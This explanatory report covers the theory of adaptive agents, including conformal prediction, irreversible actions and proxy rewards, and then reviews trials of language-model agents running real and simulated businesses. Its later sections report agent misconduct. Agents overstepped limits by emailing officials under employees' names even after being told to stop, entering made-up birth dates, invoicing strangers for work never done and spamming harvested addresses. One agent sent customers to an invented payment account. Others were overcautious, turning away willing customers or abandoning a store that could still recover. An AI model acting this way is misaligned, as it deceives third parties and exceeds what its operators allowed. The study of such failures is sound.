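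*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds that designers consistently give the model a supervisory role. The model slowly adjusts goals and coordination, while a conventional controller underneath enforces stability. The survey also finds that, in every field it covers, no one has yet established a limit on the model's errors that could be used to prove the whole loop is stable.

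A shop could divide the work in the same way. Ordinary code would place the daily orders, using a suitable k and an exact record of goods on their way, and the language model would review the stock target once a week. The designer could analyse the ordering loop with the methods above. But if the model misread a news item and raised the target from 100 units to 1,000, the code would order 900 more. The designer can have the code reject targets outside a fixed range, but this protects the shop only while the right target stays within that range.

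## What online adaptation can and cannot guarantee

Control theory's guarantees depend on knowing roughly how a system behaves. Statisticians have proved a guarantee that holds however the environment changes, but it covers only how often an agent's forecasts are wrong on average.

### A guarantee under arbitrary change

An agent that expects its shop to sell 20 units tomorrow also needs to know how far off that forecast might be. It can give a *prediction set*, a set of values meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction* builds the set from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 6 units of actual sales, the set runs from 14 to 26. This works if the days are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. If a competitor closes, the days before and after are no longer exchangeable, and sales may fall outside the set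 far more than 10% of the time.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the set after every outcome. Let α be the target error rate and α(t) the rate the agent aims for at step t. The agent uses the range that would have covered a share 1 − α(t) of past errors. If the outcome falls outside the set, err(t) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

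α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances nine hits. This is a feedback loop with a running correction, like the one that removed the shop's constant shortfall.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

1. α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the set includes every possible value, so the agent can't miss and α(t) rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the agent must miss and α(t) falls. No single step is larger than γ.
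2. Adding the updates over T steps gives α(T+1) − α(1) = γT × (α − average error rate).
3. By step 1, the left side can't exceed max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ in size. Dividing by γT gives

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

If α and α(1) are both 0.1, γ is 0.005 and T is 10,000, the right side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The agent therefore misses between 8.2% and 11.8% of the time, even if a rival chooses each day's outcome to fool it.

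The proof doesn't require sensible forecasts. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that completely random sets satisfy the same bound, as long as the agent outputs an empty set when α(t) reaches 1 and the set of all possible outcomes when it reaches 0.

This bound is of little use over 180 days to an agent that makes one forecast a day, because it permits a gap of just over 100 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts the permitted gap to 10.6 points, so the agent could still miss more than 20% of the time. A larger γ also makes the width of the sets vary more.

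In practice, the method can do much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage. Over two-year windows, its coverage differed from the target by about as much as chance alone would produce. With α(t) fixed, coverage moved far from the target for several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

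### What the average leaves open

A method can meet its long-run error target and still make many errors in a row. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that ignores the data and gives the widest possible set for the first 90% of the run, then the narrowest for the rest. Over 180 days, it could be right for the first 162 and wrong for the last 18, an error rate of exactly 10%. Adaptive conformal inference reacts to misses, but slowly. Starting from α(t) = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, it can miss 23 times in a row before its sets include everything. If those misses fall on the 23 days before Christmas, the shop may lose much of its yearly profit even though the long-run error rate still meets the target.

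The sets can also become too wide to use. A forecast that sales will be "any number" is never wrong, but it doesn't help the agent decide how much to order. A method can meet its coverage target exactly and still produce only useless forecasts. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline that, for a 90% target, would give nine all-inclusive sets and one empty set in every ten.

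Enforcing the average error rate too strictly can make forecasts worse even when nothing changes. A forecaster with a true error rate of 10% typically ends up about 30 misses above or below target after 10,000 steps, and about 300 after a million. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 never allows a gap of more than 181 misses, so in a very long run it has to widen or narrow good sets just to cancel out chance. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found that an agent can stay within a permitted gap in the error rate and still learn the correct set on stable data about as fast as ordinary conformal prediction does, provided the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T steps. Any tighter limit forces larger errors.

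The agent also has to observe the true outcomes. A shop that sells out at 20 units doesn't learn whether customers wanted 21 or 40. Outcomes may arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that the bound grows in proportion to the delay. If each outcome arrives ten steps after its forecast instead of one, the permitted gap after 10,000 steps is 18 points instead of 1.8. Delay can also make the corrections overshoot, as in the stock-ordering loop.

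An agent whose answers are never checked can ask for the correct answer to some questions instead of answering them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) proves that, over T rounds, such an agent can keep its expected coverage within order T^(−1/3) of a chosen level while asking on a share T^(−1/3) of them. In 10,000 rounds, it would ask about 460 times. The proof assumes that the sequence of questions and correct answers doesn't depend on what the agent does.

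Other work since 2021 reduces some of these weaknesses:

- Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies with different step sizes and favour those that did well recently. Their guarantee covers every stretch of a given length, not just the whole run.
- *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) also revises past predictions when new data arrive. In its tests, this made the sets up to about 30% narrower at close to the target coverage.
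- *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) seeks to guarantee the average size of the sets as well as their coverage, by comparing it with the best fixed interval in hindsight.
- Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, release a language model's answer only if its score passes a threshold. They bound the error rate among released answers at every point in the run, assuming among other things that errors become rarer as the score rises.

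### Why low average regret does not prevent disaster

A single bad payment could close a shop, whereas a missed forecast only loses it some sales. Suppose an agent running a shop has ten possible actions. Nine earn about 100 a day, and the tenth, paying a fraudulent supplier in advance, bankrupts the shop. Standard bandit algorithms try every action at least once, and their analysis counts the fatal trial as a loss of 100, one day's earnings. But if the agent tries all ten actions in the first ten days of a 180-day run, the shop loses between 17,100 and 18,000, because it earns nothing from the day of the fatal trial onwards.

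*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains how most proofs avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some reset the agent to its starting point at intervals, some assume that it can get from any state to any other, and some compare it only with the best it could do from its present state. By that last standard, a bankrupt agent performs perfectly, since no action would earn it anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly points out that an agent caught in a trap has achieved *asymptotic optimality*, the property of eventually acting as well as possible.

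Avoiding every untried action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two suppliers each offer the shop a permanent exclusive contract. One contract would raise the shop's earnings from 100 to 200 a day and the other would bankrupt it, but the agent has no evidence about which is which. If the agent declines both, the shop earns 100 a day less than it would under the good contract, for as long as it runs. If the agent signs one at random, the shop earns either 200 a day or nothing, which also averages 100 less. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent can learn which contract is good only by signing one, and it can't undo that choice.

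An agent can face almost certain ruin even when its average risk per step falls towards zero. Suppose the chance that order number t ruins the shop is 1/(t + 1). The average risk per order over the first 99 orders is only 4.2%, and it keeps falling as the agent places more. But the chance of surviving all 99 is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 99/100, which equals 1%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore measures success by the product of the survival chances at each step. It proves that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a steady rate or face almost certain catastrophe in the worst case.

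If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can ask for help only in unfamiliar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. The 2025 paper extends this result to earning high rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe.

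These results are still far from a practical guarantee. The agent does only about as well as its mentor, who may also fail to spot a fraudulent supplier. Learning can also be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the 2025 bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run. With ten numbers, a run would have to be about 4 million times as long to halve the guaranteed average loss.

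### Which actions an agent can undo

An agent can experiment more freely if it can reverse its mistakes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which may be permanent. For example, deleting the record of a payment from the context window doesn't return the money.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A change to a private price list can meet all three. An email to a customer fails the third, even if the agent later deletes its own copy.

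Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 tool servers into five classes by how hard their actions are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers actions such as reading data, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. The labels are drafts, and opinions differ on them. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 labels with help from an AI system, he kept 75, raised 67 and lowered six.

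Restoring an earlier state can cause new damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A method that merged the versions kept both people's legitimate text when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, it stopped for a decision.

Undoing a change also does not reverse its consequences. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, studied a system that rewrites its own agents' instructions. Restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brought back the old behaviour, within normal variation. But while in use, the new instructions had changed the outcomes of 17% of tasks by more than normal variation. In a shop, those outcomes might be refunds already paid or orders already cancelled.

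### When the environment reacts to the agent

Predictions can change what they predict. If a traffic app forecasts a clear road, drivers may fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with settings θ is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

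To retrain a model, developers choose the settings that would have worked best on the latest data, put them into use, collect the data that result and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles at a single *stable point*, where retraining no longer changes the model, if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the settings. The constant γ (unrelated to the step size above) is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

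Suppose customers buy more when the shelf is fuller. If the agent forecasts sales of θ units and stocks the shelf to match, the shop sells 10 + εθ units. Each time the agent retrains, it sets its next forecast to the latest sales.

| Response (ε) | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 … | Grows until something else stops it |

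Retraining can also alternate forever between two forecasts. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each completely wrong. A constant forecast of ½ would have a quarter of the squared error, but retraining never reaches it.

A stable point is not necessarily a good one, because retraining treats the latest data as fixed and doesn't account for its own effect on them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the stable point is the worst possible choice. In a shop version of this case, an agent might put effort θ, between 0 and 1, into promoting a product. If customer interest is 0.7θ and profit is effort × interest − ½θ², profit comes to 0.2θ², so full effort is best and earns 0.2.

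Suppose the agent starts there. It measures an interest of 0.7, assumes this will not change and calculates that an effort of 0.7 would earn the most. At that effort, interest falls to 0.49 and profit to 0.098. The next retraining cuts effort to 0.49 and profit to 0.048. The process settles, as the theorem guarantees, but at zero effort and zero profit, even though every step was the best response to the latest data.

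Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of the best settings, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. In this example that distance is 1.4, more than the whole range of possible efforts. The agent could still notice the problem by comparing its actual profit before and after each change. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the settings that perform best given that response. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. Their method settles in more cases and often faster, but still only at a stable point.

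The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. This assumption fails for the robot that wears out its motors and for a shop whose customers gradually lose trust in it.

### When the measured signal is only a proxy

An agent can learn only from what it measures, which may differ from what its owner wants. Suppose supplier A delivers 99% of orders on time, but a fifth of those contain the wrong goods. Supplier B delivers 95% on time, always with the right goods. An agent that counts on-time deliveries will settle on A and have no measured regret. But only 79% of A's orders arrive on time with the right goods, so over 257 orders the owner gets about 41 fewer good deliveries than from B. More delivery records would only make the agent more certain of the wrong choice.

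If the measured reward is never more than b away from the true one, the agent's true average loss can exceed its measured loss by up to 2b per step, and this gap doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Adaptive conformal inference has the same limitation. If it checks its forecasts against recorded sales, its guarantee covers sales but not the demand that went unmet when the shelf was empty.

Many language-model agents get their feedback from another language model that acts as a judge. Wang and Qi examined a judge that scored training data from 0 to 1 and was instructed to lower the score if a few tasks dominated the data. In the standard set-up, it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and the score stayed the same after the researchers deleted every mention of balance. In nine of 37 configurations, the degree of imbalance did not affect the score at all. All nine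 used the smallest of three judge models, and none produced an error message.

A judge can also be fairly accurate but make the same mistake repeatedly. In a set of 80 customer-service conversations, a trusted check that relied mainly on database records found 42 failures and 38 successes. Another judge approved 4 of the failures and rejected 8 of the successes. All four wrong approvals came from one task, and the eight wrong rejections came from two. Having the judge score more attempts at the same task wouldn't average out these errors, and an agent that learns from its scores could adopt a bad solution that the judge keeps approving.

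Wang and Qi recommend measuring a judge's agreement with a trusted check before relying on it. They also suggest removing the property the judge is supposed to assess and seeing whether its score changes. The shop can do a similar check by opening some of the boxes. If a fifth of A's deliveries contain the wrong goods, the shop has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them by inspecting ten deliveries.

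### The guarantees compared

Every method in this table works with the signal it receives, so none protects the owner against a misleading one.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Average error rate approaches the target under any change | The agent sees every outcome; sets may be empty or include everything | Clusters of errors; useful forecasts; short runs |
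| Conformal prediction with queries | Expected coverage close to a chosen level without checking the agent's answers | Correct answers on request; questions and answers don't react to the agent | Particular periods or important cases |
| CUSUM change detection | Rare false alarms and nearly the shortest possible worst-case delay | Known probabilities before and after the change | Losses before the alarm; other kinds of change |
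| Bandit learning with restarts | Limited average loss compared with the best action at each moment | Limited total change; recoverable mistakes | A single irreversible loss |
| Asking a mentor | Performance approaches the mentor's, even when some actions are irreversible | A safe mentor; similar situations call for similar actions | The mentor's own mistakes; early losses in complex environments |
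| Repeated retraining | Settles at a stable model | Data respond weakly and consistently to the model; a suitably curved loss | Poor stable points; effects that build up over time |
| Restoring a saved state | Exact return to the earlier state | Complete record; authority to restore it; no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Later work by other people; consequences before the undo |

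## Agents running businesses for weeks and months

Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in charge of simulated and real businesses for anywhere from three days to several months. These runs combine difficulties that the theorems treat separately, including hidden facts, changing conditions, late feedback and harmful mistakes. When such a business does badly, the agent may have lacked information, missed a change, forgotten something it once knew, been manipulated or simply made bad decisions. The published records are not always enough to narrow the explanation to one of these causes.

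### Simulated vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine language models on running a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has since let agents run several real businesses. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its machine. It found suppliers on the web, ordered by email, set prices and told a second agent what to put in the machine. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes outside that window. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

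Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But only three of Sonnet's five runs made money, and it sold nothing in the worst one.

Most collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. It told the second agent to stock them and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. o3-mini began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

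The agent couldn't tell for a few hours whether the delivery had arrived, but poor judgement is the more likely cause of these collapses. The agent treated an estimate as a certainty, so it concluded from the error that something else was wrong and didn't check the stock again.

Lost memory is a less likely explanation. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day each model's sales stopped and the day its 30,000-token window filled up. That result mainly rules out the length of the text as the only cause. Forgetting remains possible, because a full window starts to drop old messages, and Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled. A second test, which covered only one small model, gives more direct evidence against forgetting. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with smaller ones, although it should have forgotten less.

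Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the simulated world harder to operate in. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent runs the vending machine for a full year and has better tools for notes and reminders. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

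The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate and showed no decline during the year, so long runs don't inevitably lead to collapses like those of 2025. Andon Labs reports that these models also got good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. An agent can't see the lowest price a supplier will accept, so some of the difference between models comes from how well they search for hidden information.

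According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The estimate doesn't mean that anyone has reached that amount. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but few trends in AI have stayed linear for that long.

### A year of online orders

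*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and three universities, is a harder simulation built from real sales records. It uses 98,843 products from Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, with a year of daily demand for each. The agent runs an online store for 365 simulated days and can act every 12 hours. The store holds no stock and pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders. It receives the customer's money only some days after delivery, so growing too fast can use up its cash.

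Shi and colleagues define the task as a POMDP. The expected number of orders for a product in a given hour is

D × w × r × ℓ × (p/p_ref)^(−ε).

Here D is the product's real demand that day, and w is the hour's share of it. The factor r depends on the store's rating, and ℓ on how long the product has been listed. The price is p, the reference price is p_ref, and ε measures how strongly customers react to the difference. The agent can see its own price and rating but not the product's demand.

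The factor ℓ rises for 14 days after a product is listed and then slowly falls. After 180 days, it is at about 30% of its peak, so an agent that never renews its range loses customers even if demand for its products stays the same. Suppliers can also raise prices, withdraw products or ship late, usually for one to four weeks. Refunds and bad reviews appear up to a week after delivery.

Each store began with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit, and room for 50 products. Eight models each made three runs with each of two kinds of software, ReAct and Hermes, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct uses the store's tools in a simple loop, while Hermes adds planning, code and more elaborate memory. For comparison, three people without experience in online selling ran the store for a simulated year, spread over five calendar days. A simple program also ran the store. Every day, it removed products that hadn't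 sold for a week or whose supplier had a problem, then filled the gaps using keywords from a daily market report.

The table gives averages for the people, the program and some of the agents. "Lowest activity" is the share of decision points at which the operator used a tool during its least active 30 days.

| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Lowest activity | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
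| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 32% | 1,138 |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 23,960 | 3,398 | 18% | 969 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 11% | 815 |
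| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 31% | 660 |

The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, earned 27.3% of the human average. Its results varied so much between runs that its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. This matters because Alibaba also makes the Qwen models. The simple program did better than six of the 16 combinations of model and software. Three people are too few to show how well a typical person would do, but the gap is large and none of the three was an experienced seller.

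### Whether inactivity explains the gap

Many agents did less as the year went on. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted at 68% of its decision points in the first quarter and 23% in the last. In one run with Hermes, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, then took no action at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points. Shi and colleagues note that useful actions were still available, so its inaction was poor judgement.

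But inactivity can't explain most of the gap. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active almost all year and made nearly as many tool calls as the people did, yet it ended with 19% of their net assets. It was less active with Hermes but earned more. The simple program never missed a day and still finished far behind. Across the 16 combinations, final net assets have a rank correlation of only 0.36 with lowest activity but 0.73 with total tool calls. Agents that did more work tended to earn more, although stronger models may both work more and decide better.

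The people made more profit mainly because they sold more. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct made about 38 yuan of profit per order, compared with about 23 for the people, but the people sold over nine times as many items from about the same number of listings. Problem orders don't explain the gap in sales, since a slightly larger share of the people's orders went wrong. Store ratings don't explain it either, because they were similar and within the range that leaves demand unchanged.

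That leaves the choice of products and their prices. The average product in the people's stores rose from the 56th percentile of demand in June to above the 80th in December and January, while the agents' products improved less or less consistently. The agents had daily market reports and their own sales figures. If the people's dashboard showed only what the agents' tools showed, the people lacked the same information, so hidden information alone can't explain the gap. As in RetailBench, the agents' main weakness was probably that they made poor use of the evidence they had to keep up with changing demand.

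Some individual errors have clearer causes. In one run with Hermes, demand for each product was independent of demand for the others, but this rule was hidden from the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It could have tested this theory by watching whether sales of the remaining products rose. Instead, it recorded the theory in its memory and so kept acting on it.

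In a run with Qwen3.7-Max, the cause was a memory error. On day 282, the agent misremembered the simulation's end as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the store, although 83 days remained. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

With better software (Hermes instead of ReAct), final net assets were 53% higher on average, and seven of the eight models improved. Hermes changes planning, memory and code tools together, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

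### An office shop

A simulation contains only the kinds of surprise its designers thought of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler, and Anthropic's employees were the customers. The agent could search the web, keep notes and set prices.

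The agent lost money. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes, which had become a fad among the staff, and selling them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without first looking up the cost, which was available, so the error was one of judgement. It also turned down a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The usual causes don't explain this last error well, because nobody had misled the agent and nothing had changed.

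Manipulation was the clearest problem. Employees talked the agent into discount codes, price cuts and free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. It's unclear from the account whether it forgot its decision or gave in to new requests. Anthropic says memory was a substantial challenge, but also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

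On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing an explanation that involved April Fools' Day. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended. The agent had discovered that some details of its set-up weren't as described, for example that its "email" was really the messaging service Slack, but nobody has shown that this discovery set off the confusion.

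Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. It also gave the agent customer records, a web browser, reminders and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. This supports the view that the agent had previously failed to look up facts available to it.

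Anthropic changed several things at once, however, so the effect of each measure is uncertain. The customers, who were staff, also grew tired of asking for discounts. An agent can therefore appear to have learned to resist pressure when it is only facing less of it.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the new agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

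The agent remained easy to mislead. An employee had to stop it from signing a contract to fix the price of onions for later delivery, which a 1958 US law forbids. The agent lacked this fact but could have looked it up. After a staff member persuaded it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, it announced that a human employee had been elected to the post. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version of the shop, they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. These people set out to deceive the agent, so manipulation is the obvious cause.

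Andon Labs had the same experience with its other vending machines. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

### A store and a café open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease and gave the agent $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. The agent chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It supervises the shop through cameras, email and a phone.

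Good Morning America reported early figures of about $7,500 a month for rent, about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in revenue. The agent expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing the news site SFGate, reports that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September. The visiting reporter found no other customers and little worth buying.

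These figures don't show how much of the loss was the agent's fault. If the shop pays its rent out of the $100,000, five months' rent would come to about $37,500, nearly the whole decline. An experienced shopkeeper might also have struggled with that rent. But the agent chose the stock, and a mixture of board games, candles and paperbacks that few people buy suggests it judged demand poorly. Demand may also have changed, which would make early sales a poor guide to later ones. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted on the shop's website 13 days after the opening, the agent wrote that curiosity about AI brought some customers in but would not sustain a three-year lease.

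In the best-documented failure, the agent lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months the agent gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs finally asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. The agent then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The most likely cause is memory. The agent still had the policy and found it when told to look, but nothing had prompted it to look at the right moment. Leniency may also have contributed, as it did in the office shop.

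Other errors come from a poor view of the shop. Slashdot, citing the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reported that the agent repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Hidden information and lost memory both seem to have contributed, since a person in the room would have checked the cover once, and a lasting note about it would have prevented the repeated requests. Carson sometimes ignored instructions that would have left the sales floor empty, and said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". The staff may therefore be preventing some of the agent's mistakes from doing damage.

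Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent based on Google's Gemini and a budget of about $21,000. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Part of that spending went to one-time setup costs, so the two figures don't measure the café's regular losses.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode. The agent couldn't see the kitchen, so it may have made this mistake because it lacked information, although it could have asked what equipment there was. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones, which looks like poor judgement rather than a lack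 of information.

The agent often missed the bakery's ordering deadline or ordered too much bread, and on some days the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Put in Charge of Stockholm Café Struggles to Run the*. The agent may have forgotten the deadline, lost track of earlier orders or misjudged demand. The published accounts don't show which, and each problem would need a different remedy.

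PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a different kind of failure. The agent wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name because it expected a faster reply to a human name. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it then did the same under another employee's name. The first time, the agent deliberately chose an improper method. The second time, it may have forgotten the instruction or applied it only to the first employee's name.

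### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) tested three of the newest models in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a card, a browser, email and web hosting. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers.

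| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95–503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130–311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. With five businesses per model, the only difference clearly larger than chance would explain is that Astra lost less than Neon. The gap between Astra and Fable is about 1.3 standard errors, and half of Fable's losses came from one business, which sold funeral programmes.

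Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and asked for human help 21 times. It also took the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away willing customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but based this more on pessimism than on data. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses. Ranking agents by average profit over 77 hours favours inactivity, so it is a poor measure of which agent could build a business. The result doesn't show whether Astra's caution was bad judgement about the market or a sensible response to a short deadline.

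Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically turn about 4%. At 4%, it would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. If the extra sales had been of average size, they would have brought in roughly $940 before the cost of serving the customers, slightly less than the $1,013 its businesses lost. Weak selling therefore explains much of Fable's loss, but matching the typical rate would not have produced a profit in such a short time. A new business usually has to pay for a website and advertising before it finds regular customers.

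Neon finished tasks that the other models passed on to people, but it also promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered made-up dates of birth in online forms. Fable refused to enter a false date in a similar case. Neon's errors could both have happened in an unchanging, fully visible environment.

Bottleneck Labs, another company, had found much the same in September. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible within 72 hours. None earned any revenue. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for over 40 hours without a break. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them unwanted messages. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once.

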